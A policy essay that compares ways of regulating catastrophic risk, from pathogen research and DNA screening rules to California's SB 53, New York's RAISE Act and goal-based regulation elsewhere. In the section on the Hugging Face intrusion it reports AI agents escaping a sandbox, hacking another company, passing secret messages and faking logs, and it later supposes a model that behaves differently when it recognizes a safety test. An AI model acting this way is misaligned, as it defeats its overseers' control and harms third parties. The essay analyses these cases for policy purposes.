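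In ASM (2026), the American Society for Microbiology complained that the definitions were broad, the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous, and the penalty was high. These problems make each other worse. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their work falls within the definitions, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. After a wrong answer, a researcher or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A cautious researcher may abandon harmless work or submit it for review, which should take no more than 90 days.

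Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins, told Science that the policy was meant to chill infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, also had doubts. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reproduces his comment in the same Science report that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy therefore leaves the real decision to whoever applies it. It gave funding agencies 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance.

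Wain-Hobson, a virologist, defends the breadth and welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain research because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce. He is right about lists, since one compiled in 2018 could not have named the virus that causes COVID-19. But his argument supports a broad duty to ask for a review much better than it supports a broad ban with severe penalties. If a definition is too wide, a review requirement delays some useful projects, but a ban can end them.

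Although the policy's outcome test can cover every pathogen, the policy still leaves out many of the people who might create one. Its penalties are tied to federal funding, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. The ban also generally excludes purely computational work, such as using software to design a new agent. A government group will monitor developments in biology and AI, but nobody has to stop designing an agent until a proposal includes plans to make it.

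Draft B is also an outcome test, so an AI developer reading its phrase "foreseeable and material risk" would face much the same uncertainty as these researchers.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence in a text file. Checking those orders doesn't require anyone to predict the result of an experiment, but the law still has to specify what the supplier looks for.

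A 2024 federal framework restricted where recipients of federal research money could buy synthetic DNA. The May 2025 order directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days and called for screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". It also called for a plan to cover work done without federal money and a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's powers.

Like research policy, the screening standard has been moving away from lists. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explains that from October 13, 2026, suppliers were to look for sequences whose function makes them dangerous, rather than sequences that resemble something on a government list. The new standard is closer to the law's goal and should cope better with new sequences. However, judging what a sequence does takes scientific knowledge that may be incomplete, while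 comparing it with a list is largely mechanical. The government had promised guidance on this before the deadline, but Ram reported on October 2 that it had not appeared.

A new federal policy also sets deadlines for buyers. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a summary of regulatory changes, by July 13, 2027, recipients of federal funds must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the policy. By October 11, 2027, they must do the same for benchtop synthesis machines, so the policy will also cover laboratories that make their own DNA instead of ordering it. Biosecurity experts gave the new rules "tempered praise", according to a Science report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

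These rules rely on the government's power as a funder. A supplier that wants university customers has a strong commercial reason to comply, but one that serves only private buyers has less reason to. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill, would have directed HHS to make screening mandatory for suppliers, but Congress did not pass it.

### Using a purpose test and a list together

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a purpose test to define what it bans and a list to guide inspections. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless a state holds them for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that suit those purposes. The list, set out in schedules, names chemicals that states must declare and inspectors may check. A chemical missing from the schedules can still be a weapon, so a gap in the list limits inspections but not the ban. This arrangement depends on inspectors,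 which the biological treaty lacks.

US criminal law similarly separates the general prohibition in section 175 from the select agent offense in section 175b. Section 175 can carry severe penalties without much unfairness, because someone who builds a weapon doesn't need a list to know what it is for. Section 175b supports routine duties such as registration and secure storage, which need clear instructions. Even the 2026 research policy uses lists. It leaves the select agent rules in force and requires officials to publish and annually review a list of foreign entities whose research the government will not fund.

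The same division could make the outcome test easier to follow. Agencies could publish two lists of examples, one of research that normally needs review and one of research that normally does not, and update both as evidence changes. A tuberculosis researcher whose work was on the second list could proceed without review unless the experiment gave an obvious new reason for concern. Researchers would have to submit unlisted work that might produce a dangerous outcome, and those who hid it would face the heaviest penalties. This would keep the broad scope Wain-Hobson wants and give researchers some of the clarity of the 2024 policy.

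A list would still lag behind new discoveries. If scientists identified a dangerous virus the day after HHS finished its review, the ban on biological weapons would apply to it at once, but no laboratory would have to register its samples as a select agent until HHS added the virus to the list.

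## Turning a harm to be prevented into a duty

An inspector can check the samples in a laboratory's freezer against a list, but has nothing comparable to check under a law against AI-assisted pandemics. If no pandemic happens, nobody can tell whether developers were careful or lucky. The legislature therefore has to attach a duty to something that exists before any pandemic, such as a test result, a written plan or a decision to release a model.

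For many harms, legislators can use a performance standard, which requires a result and leaves the method to the regulated party. For example, a law can limit the mercury in a factory's waste water, and an inspector can test the water every week. A ban on causing a pandemic is also a performance standard, but an inspector could find a violation only after the pandemic had started. One substitute is to forbid companies to create an unreasonable risk of the harm, much as Draft B does. Another is a management-based duty, which requires a company to plan for the risk, document the plan and follow it. The California and New York bills on frontier AI started out with both, but the laws the two states ended up with rely mostly on the management-based duty.

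### How large a harm

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk". The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

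- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same definition, according to Gluck. An earlier version of SB 53 set the number at 100 deaths or serious injuries, as an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows.

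Each limit excludes some harms. If a model helped with 1,000 separate poisonings that killed 40 people each, 40,000 people would die, but no single incident would reach the threshold. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, however large. A pandemic that began with one release of a virus would presumably be a single incident even if the deaths were spread over two years, though SB 53 does not define "incident".

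The $1 billion threshold is not indexed to inflation. If prices rise 3% a year, $1 billion will buy in 20 years what about $550 million buys today (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). The law will then cover smaller disasters than it does now, without anyone having decided that it should. The threshold of 50 deaths will stay the same, so the dollar threshold will fall relative to it.

The dollar threshold would decay slowly, though. At 3% inflation, it would take about 78 years to lose nine-tenths of its value, while a compute threshold might decay that far in 15 to 30 months. Adding a sentence that indexes the dollar threshold to inflation would also fix the problem. SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers every year, but it doesn't require anyone to review the harm threshold.

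### A 1 in 100,000 chance

A death threshold is harder to apply to a disaster that is very large and very unlikely. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised this in 2025 with Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act. If COVID-19 killed about 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a similar pandemic amounts to 100 expected deaths. The threshold in Bores's bill was also 100 deaths, so a model that created this chance might seem to just meet it.

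The original RAISE bill and SB 53 each use a number of deaths to define how severe an event must be, and a separate word for how likely it must be, "unreasonable" in RAISE and "material" in SB 53. Neither counts expected deaths. An event that would kill ten million people is 200,000 times over SB 53's threshold, but the act gives no figure for "material", so it is unclear whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of that event would qualify.

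There is a good case that it is. If we value a life at $10 million, a round number close to those US agencies use, 100 expected deaths equal a loss of $1 billion, so a developer that could remove the risk for $20 million ought to do so. Small risks also add up. If 20 models each carried this risk in a given year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 5,000, or 2,000 expected deaths, even though each developer could call its own share negligible.

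Nobody can measure a chance this small. To rule it out, a developer would need to be more than 99.999% sure that its model would not contribute to such a pandemic, and Labenz thought it very hard to be that sure about anything. If a risk of this size counted as material, no developer could show that its model was free of catastrophic risk.

In practice, developers decide how large a risk must be to count as material. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it sets and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. One company could treat a risk of 1 in 100,000 as material, while another could set the minimum at 1 in 1,000. As long as each followed its published approach, the state would have trouble objecting to either.

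### "Materially contribute"

A person who wants to start a pandemic also needs equipment, materials and some skill, so an AI model would rarely be the only cause. The words "materially contribute" allow for that. Gluck notes that earlier wording in the RAISE Act was harder to satisfy, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. Read literally, the law would have covered almost nothing, since a pandemic is not the probable result of releasing a model even when the risk is alarming, though a court might have read "probable" more loosely.

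SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly available in "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook, but not by pointing to another company's model. Bores explained the same idea to Labenz with the example of a general overview of nuclear weapons that anyone could find on Google.

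The exclusion is easy to apply to a single fact but much harder to apply to help that combines facts. Suppose a model gathers 20 public papers, identifies which of their methods do not work and answers a user's questions about the rest. Every fact may be public, but a library would not provide the same help. A developer would argue that the information was already available, and the state would reply that the "expert-level assistance" was not. The state should win, because the law is meant to prevent pandemics, but the text does not guarantee that outcome.

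### From a ban to a published plan

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, Mission Local reports. Newsom objected that the bill could curtail innovation, but he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) quotes his veto message and describes SB 53, which followed a year later, as a compromise that required transparency instead of regulatory control.

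SB 53 does not ban unreasonable risk. It mentions "due care" only in the legislature's opening findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Findings can guide a court, but they don't create a duty.

New York reached the same result more slowly. The bill that Bores discussed on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 would have stopped large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after the legislature agreed to amend it substantially. In her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she emphasized published frameworks and incident reports. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White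 explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | RAISE as Bores described it in 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | 100 deaths or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Ban on deploying at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yes | No | No |
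| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does about the results, how it protects model weights and how it manages risks from using models internally. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about any of this. New York's requirements are nearly identical, but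 large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and renew the filing every two years.

In both states only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the penalties are small. California's SB 53 sets fines only for large developers. A company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller companies with frontier models must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they fail to.

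So the legislatures removed the direct duty and kept the safety plans, which the earlier bills had also required. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model gives expert-level help with a pandemic virus. The company publishes an honest summary of the results and releases the model anyway, under a framework that permits this when a competitor is about to do the same. The original RAISE bill would have let the attorney general argue that the release was unreasonable, but it is hard to find a provision of SB 53 that the company would have broken.

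A company can still violate the duty to follow a plan if it promises more than it does. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, found the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little. By his summary, a company must adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Fortune, 2026). An outsider could make the accusation only because the plan was public, which is an advantage over a secret plan.

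The same rule gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans, since a precise commitment is easier to break. They can also change a plan that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not learn of a weaker commitment until a month after it took effect.

### Bores on specificity and change

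Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry for nearly a decade before his election. Labenz asked him how a developer could know whether it had tested a model well enough to count as reasonable. Bores gave what he called the "totally unsatisfying answer" that law often relies on a reasonable-person standard because legislators cannot specify everything in advance.

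He explained that choice by saying that people rightly want a bill to specify what they must do, but also want it to evolve, because the right precautions may be different in six months. He did not think a statute had to last a thousand years, since the legislature can always amend it, but he also did not want to defer so much that companies would not know what the law required. About as many people had asked for more specificity as for less government direction, which he took as a sign of balance.

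That last inference is weak, because a badly drafted bill can also annoy both sides. The reasonable-person standard, however, can adapt to change without an amendment to the statute. A precaution unknown in 2025 could be common by 2028, and a court could then treat its absence as unreasonable. But the standard works best when there are many similar cases to compare. Bores expected his bill to cover perhaps ten companies, and one attorney general per state would bring few lawsuits against them.

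Bores said that the bill largely let companies grade their own homework, with two limits. An outside auditor would check whether a company had followed its plan and best practices, and the reasonableness standard would rule out a plan that amounted to "we don't care about safety". Neither limit is in the final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists the audit and the whistleblower protections among the parts that New York dropped. New York also dropped the ban on unreasonable risk.

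Labenz had suggested something similar to soften the bill, asking whether New York could require the plan and put less weight on enforcing what was reasonable. Bores replied that the bill was already the compromise, since he had sent drafts to five or six major AI companies and revised them in response. He considered four parts essential: standards for the plan, outside audits, whistleblower protections and disclosure of serious incidents. The final act kept the plan and the disclosures.

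Bores also defended the ban in modest terms. He compared developers to tobacco companies that knew from their own research that smoking caused cancer. If a developer's own tests showed that a model was likely to cause deaths, the developer would have to act. He doubted that any model then on the market came close to the threshold, and he thought any company's board would be comfortable with a policy of not causing 100 deaths. If so, the ban would have required little change from careful companies, but it would have constrained a company that was tempted to go ahead despite a bad test result.

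### Illinois requires an audit

In 2026 Illinois restored one of the missing parts, a requirement for third-party safety auditors. Its SB 315, by State Representative Daniel Didech, is the first US law to include one, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The same year, California passed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. But as Jefferson Public Radio points out, neither California law requires companies to use these organizations or auditors.

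Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member behind AB 1405, defends it in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Bores argued in almost the opposite terms, but their positions are closer than they sound because he had also wanted an auditor.

Nobody can inspect a pandemic that hasn't happened, but an auditor can inspect a company's tests, records and security measures. If the auditor compares these with the company's own plan, though, even an excellent audit can confirm that the company followed a poor plan. An auditor may also go easy on a client. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt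 dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark alongside a proposal that state officials, not the companies, assign evaluations to auditors.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds.

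| What a developer must report | The July 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no report of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
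| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He is clearly right about the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, but less obviously right about deception. In an independent report published later in August, METR found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Their ability to do this while breaking into another company's servers seems like decent evidence of increased risk.

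The deception clause exempts tests, but only when the deception occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so it at least arguably had a duty to report. The office that receives the reports disagreed. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

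State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, but nobody can test that now. The original RAISE bill is some evidence that broader wording was available. One of its reportable incidents was a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this increased the risk of critical harm. The agents' behavior fits that description, and nobody would have had to prove deception or injury, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

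SB 53 uses its extreme harm threshold both to guide developers' safety plans and to define which incidents they must report, and the threshold suits the first purpose much better. It makes sense for a safety plan to focus on disasters that kill more than 50 people. When the state wants a warning, however, the same threshold means that most reports arrive after the disaster. Near misses are the most useful incidents for a regulator to hear about, yet most of the definition excludes them. Newsom's spokesperson defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the act's yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident.

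On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the intrusion. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These claims rest on much older and more general law. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

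### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The gap is wider for pandemics than for cyberattacks. Suppose a developer discovers from its records that a user got expert-level help with a dangerous virus and seems to have made it, but nobody is ill yet. No one has stolen the model's weights, the developer has not lost control of the model, and the model has not deceived anyone. SB 53 would not require a report. Its 24-hour deadline for alerting the authorities to an imminent risk of death applies only to critical safety incidents, and this would not yet be one. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not apply either.

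A responsible company would call the police anyway, and legislators may have assumed that the law covered this case. Wiener's California State Senate press release cites "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) as an example of what developers must report. But the enacted definition covers such a threat only once it has caused harm.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The proposal describes conduct rather than a number of deaths or dollars, so a developer could recognize that conduct at once. But the description closely follows the July intrusion. It would not cover an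 agent that used a valid account to order the DNA for a virus, because the agent would not bypass anyone's security controls or compromise confidential information.

Newsom's September 2026 order called for recommendations on reporting a wider category, "a range of loss-of-control incidents". That category would still exclude the case of the user with the virus, since a model that does what its user wants is not out of control. The recommendations, released in November, would expand incident reporting, shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters. They would also have the state set baseline safety standards for companies, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills when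 they return on December 7.

A drafter could cover both the agent and the user by requiring developers to report any event that gives them reasonable grounds to believe one of the listed disasters has become materially more likely. That wording is vague, and Labenz's worry about the original RAISE bill would apply to it. He pointed out that coding assistants often do things their users did not request, such as altering a database, and wondered whether each case would be an incident. Bores answered that it would count only if it raised the risk of a critical harm, and that the bill largely relied on companies to judge this. The state could help them by publishing examples of what to report, such as the unexplained order for viral DNA, and what not to report, such as the altered database.

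## How goal-based laws have worked in other fields

The frontier AI laws are too new to show whether a duty to plan for disasters prevents them. Goal-based laws have governed other fields for decades, with results ranging from a long fall in British workplace deaths to a housing failure that cost New Zealand, by the lowest estimate, about 6% of a year's national output.

### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based regulation

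Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, classifies regulation in two ways. The first is whether a law requires a means, such as fitting a guard to a machine, or an end, such as keeping a pollutant below a limit. The second is whether it addresses a single contributor to a problem or the whole problem.

| | A single contributor | The whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the means | Prescriptive: "put up a warning sign in these colors" | Management-based: "study your risks, write a plan and follow it" |
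| Commands the end | Performance-based: "keep mercury in waste water below this limit" | General duty or liability: "do not endanger the public" |

Most discussions cover the prescriptive, performance-based and management-based types and leave out the general duty, but Draft B is a general duty.

The best type of regulation depends largely on what the regulator can find out. A prescriptive rule works well if firms are much alike and the regulator knows which precaution prevents the harm. A performance standard needs a result that someone can measure at a reasonable cost. Management-based regulation is for cases where the result is hard to measure and firms differ too much for one precaution to suit them all. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and found that it can be effective. Massachusetts,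 for example, tried to reduce the danger from toxic chemicals by requiring factories to plan how to use less of them, without setting emissions limits.

The evidence behind such advice is thinner than its popularity suggests. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) called the reasons for favoring performance standards "largely theoretical and conjectural". He concluded that governments should look closely at how officials would enforce each option and what side effects it might have, but he did not conclude that they should avoid performance standards.

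These conditions suggest three questions about any goal-based law. Can anyone measure the result? Do failures happen often enough for people to learn from them? Does the regulator have the skill to judge what firms are doing?

### Britain's general duty at work

Until 1974, British safety law consisted largely of detailed rules for particular workplaces, such as factories, mines and shops. That year, the Health and Safety at Work Act added an overarching duty for employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts had already interpreted that phrase as requiring an employer to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

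The Act gives employers more than that sentence to go on. Ministers can make specific regulations under it, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), approves codes of practice. An employer may depart from a code, but if someone is hurt, the employer will have to show that its own method was as good.

Employee deaths have fallen by about 85% since 1974, according to the law firm Stewarts. HSE's *Latest annual work-related fatalities published* (2025) records 495 worker deaths in 1981 and 223 in 2004/05. Accidents killed 126 workers in 2025/26, provisionally the lowest annual total outside the pandemic years, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain* (2026).

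It is much harder to say how much of this the Act achieved. Stewarts itself notes that better technology and changes in the kinds of work people do may explain part of the fall. Changes in work alone can have a large effect. In an invented example, half of a country's workers have dangerous jobs that kill 10 in 100,000 a year, and the other half have office jobs that kill 1 in 100,000. If the dangerous jobs shrink to a tenth of the total, the average death rate drops from 5.5 to 1.9 per 100,000, or by 65%, without any job becoming safer. Britain lost most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry in these decades.

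The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The number of deaths fell by an average of about 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2004/05, and about 2.7% a year after that. A general duty could produce a long, steady decline like this, because what is "reasonably practicable" grows as equipment improves, but so could the slow disappearance of dangerous jobs. The Act probably helped, and it clearly did not stop workplaces from becoming safer, but nobody can derive its share of the 85% from these figures.

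Accidents are also easier to address than slow-developing diseases. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024 as a result of past exposure, according to HSE (2026). That is 17 times the number of workers who died in accidents in 2025/26. The disease usually appears decades after someone breathes in the fibers, so an employer in 1975 could have had an excellent accident record while exposing its staff to a far deadlier hazard. Britain banned the most dangerous types of asbestos by name in 1985 and the rest in 1999, rather than relying on the general duty alone.

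Accidents were about as well suited to goal-based law as a problem can be. Officials learn of a death within days, and there are enough deaths each year to show which practices are dangerous. Inspectors can also spot dangers before anyone dies. Falls from a height are the most common cause of these deaths, and anyone with a little training can see that a roof has no guardrail.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

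New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect on January 1, 1993. For example, the code required walls and roofs to keep out water adequately, but builders could choose how. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was economic, since the government expected that giving builders more freedom would make construction more innovative and efficient.

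Many builders chose badly, putting up houses with flat, sealed cladding, little or no roof overhang, and no drainage gap behind the cladding. Some framed them in untreated timber, which rots if it stays wet. Each choice might have been tolerable alone, but together they let water into the wall and kept it there. The rot was invisible from outside, so builders kept repeating the design for years before owners discovered the damage.

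PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost at NZ$11.3 billion, according to Zuccollo and Hensen's *Weathertight buildings* (2012). Another estimate, which assumed that 110,000 homes would need repairs or rebuilding at an average of NZ$300,000 each, reached NZ$33 billion. Zuccollo and Hensen report that many people regard the episode as a standard example of how not to do performance-based regulation.

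The code depended on someone checking whether an unfamiliar wall would work. Local authorities did much of this checking, and private certifiers could do it too. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* describes a decentralized system with weak feedback, in which what one authority learned about a failing design did not reliably reach the others. It also distinguishes risk from uncertainty. An insurer can price the risk that a familiar roof will leak because it has records of thousands of similar roofs, but it has no such records for a new combination of materials, designs and inspectors. The government had expected insurance and lawsuits to discipline builders, but neither identified or priced the main causes of the leaks in time.

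Peter May, an American political scientist, thinks goal-based regimes often fail because of gaps in accountability. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, compared building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. He found that such gaps can undermine regulation and allow "subtle forms of regulatory capture", in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. He concluded that a regime's design has to fit its circumstances. The gaps were expensive in New Zealand, where the company that built a house had often closed by the time the owner found rot, leaving the local authority that had approved the house as the only party to sue.

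The goal-based wording was not the only possible cause of New Zealand's leaking buildings. At about the same time, the country opened inspection to private firms, and builders began to use untreated timber. Vancouver also had a wave of leaking apartment buildings in the same period, under a more prescriptive code. New Zealand's legislators evidently did not think the goal was the mistake. In 2004 they adopted a new regime that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on these reforms, describes as still performance-based but more conservative.

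### Volkswagen and the emissions test

US law capped the amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, that a car could emit per mile and let manufacturers decide how to stay below the cap. Unlike New Zealand's inspectors, who had no good test for a wall, US regulators had a test for these emissions. They mostly ran it in a laboratory, where the car drove on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

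Volkswagen wrote software that recognized emissions tests and turned on certain emissions controls that did not operate in ordinary driving, according to Yacobucci (2015) in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million American diesel cars. More than a year earlier, a team at West Virginia University had tested cars on the road and found that one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level and another 10 to 20 times (Fortune, 2015). Volkswagen later said the deception affected 11 million vehicles worldwide.

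In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese points out that the law expressly banned "defeat devices", so Volkswagen had broken it however well its cars did on the emissions test. He compares the case to schools that teach pupils how to pass a test instead of the subject. The ban was a goal-based backstop. Once someone had the evidence, it let the government punish a company that had passed the official test.

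EPA had also seen a similar case in 1998, when it sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines. They agreed to pay $83 million, then the agency's largest enforcement settlement. Volkswagen's bill came to $14.7 billion, Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. AEI's *The Volkswagen emissions scandal and the urge for collective punishment* argues that Volkswagen was not typical, because other carmakers used a different technology that also controlled emissions on the road. That argument became less convincing in 2020, when Daimler agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American claims that its Mercedes diesels had defeat devices too.

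Volkswagen's deception was unusually easy to expose once somebody tested the cars on the road, because nearly every trip was a violation and a researcher with portable equipment could measure the emissions. Regulators still missed it for years. If a developer's duty under Draft B depended on a published test of whether its model helps people make viruses, a model that behaved differently when it recognized the test would pass, perhaps without anyone at the company having intended it. Nobody could run the equivalent of a road test to find out.

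### The Clean Air Act and greenhouse gases

The US Clean Air Act is probably the best example of old wording that applied to a new problem. Congress wrote its main provisions in the 1970s, with smog and soot in mind. The section on vehicles covers "any air pollutant" that EPA's head judges to contribute to pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Grist's *Trump Just Killed the EPA's Ability to Fight Climate Change* notes that the act counts effects on weather and climate as effects on public welfare.

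The George W. Bush administration argued that Congress had not authorized EPA to deal with climate change. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that EPA had to decide, based on the science, whether those from new vehicles endanger people. The Court did not order the agency to regulate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that the duty to regulate arises only after an "endangerment finding" that a pollutant may endanger the public and that emissions from the source in question contribute to it.

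EPA took more than two years to make the finding. On December 7, 2009, it concluded that six greenhouse gases threatened current and future generations, according to Down To Earth's *Trump's plan to wipe out US climate rules* (2026). It set its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in 2010 and later revised them many times. EPA did all of this without Congress passing a climate law, which is what an evergreen statute should make possible.

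In February 2026, EPA withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) bases the decision on the agency's new reading of the section, under which it has no power to set standards in response to global climate change. If the courts accept that reading, a later administration could not restore the finding without an act of Congress.

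The 2007 decision is an obvious obstacle to the agency's reading. Jonathan Adler, a law professor, once drafted a brief making much the same argument about the act, but he considers EPA's case weak. In Reason's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), he writes that the Supreme Court has settled what the section means and rarely reconsiders its readings of statutes. EPA replies that later rulings limiting agencies' powers have changed the legal position.

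The repeal remains in force while the courts decide. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) describes two main challenges, one by 17 health and environmental organizations and another by a coalition that includes 24 states. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on October 5, 2026, a federal appeals court refused a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal during their own case.

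Power plant rules are following a similar path. In September 2026, EPA repealed most of its 2024 carbon rules for power plants, effective November 16. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the repeal rests mainly on cost and feasibility, and that some standards for new plants survive for now. EPA has also proposed to withdraw the findings behind those standards. A coalition led by New York challenged the repeal on October 1, according to Setty's *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (2026).

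Estimates of what is at stake differ widely. EPA (2026) estimates that the power plant repeal will save up to $310 billion. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, estimates that the vehicle and power plant rollbacks together, including some that EPA has only proposed, will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the lost health and climate benefits at more than five times the savings. Emissions from a chimney can be measured directly, but these estimates depend on models of electricity demand, air chemistry and the climate.

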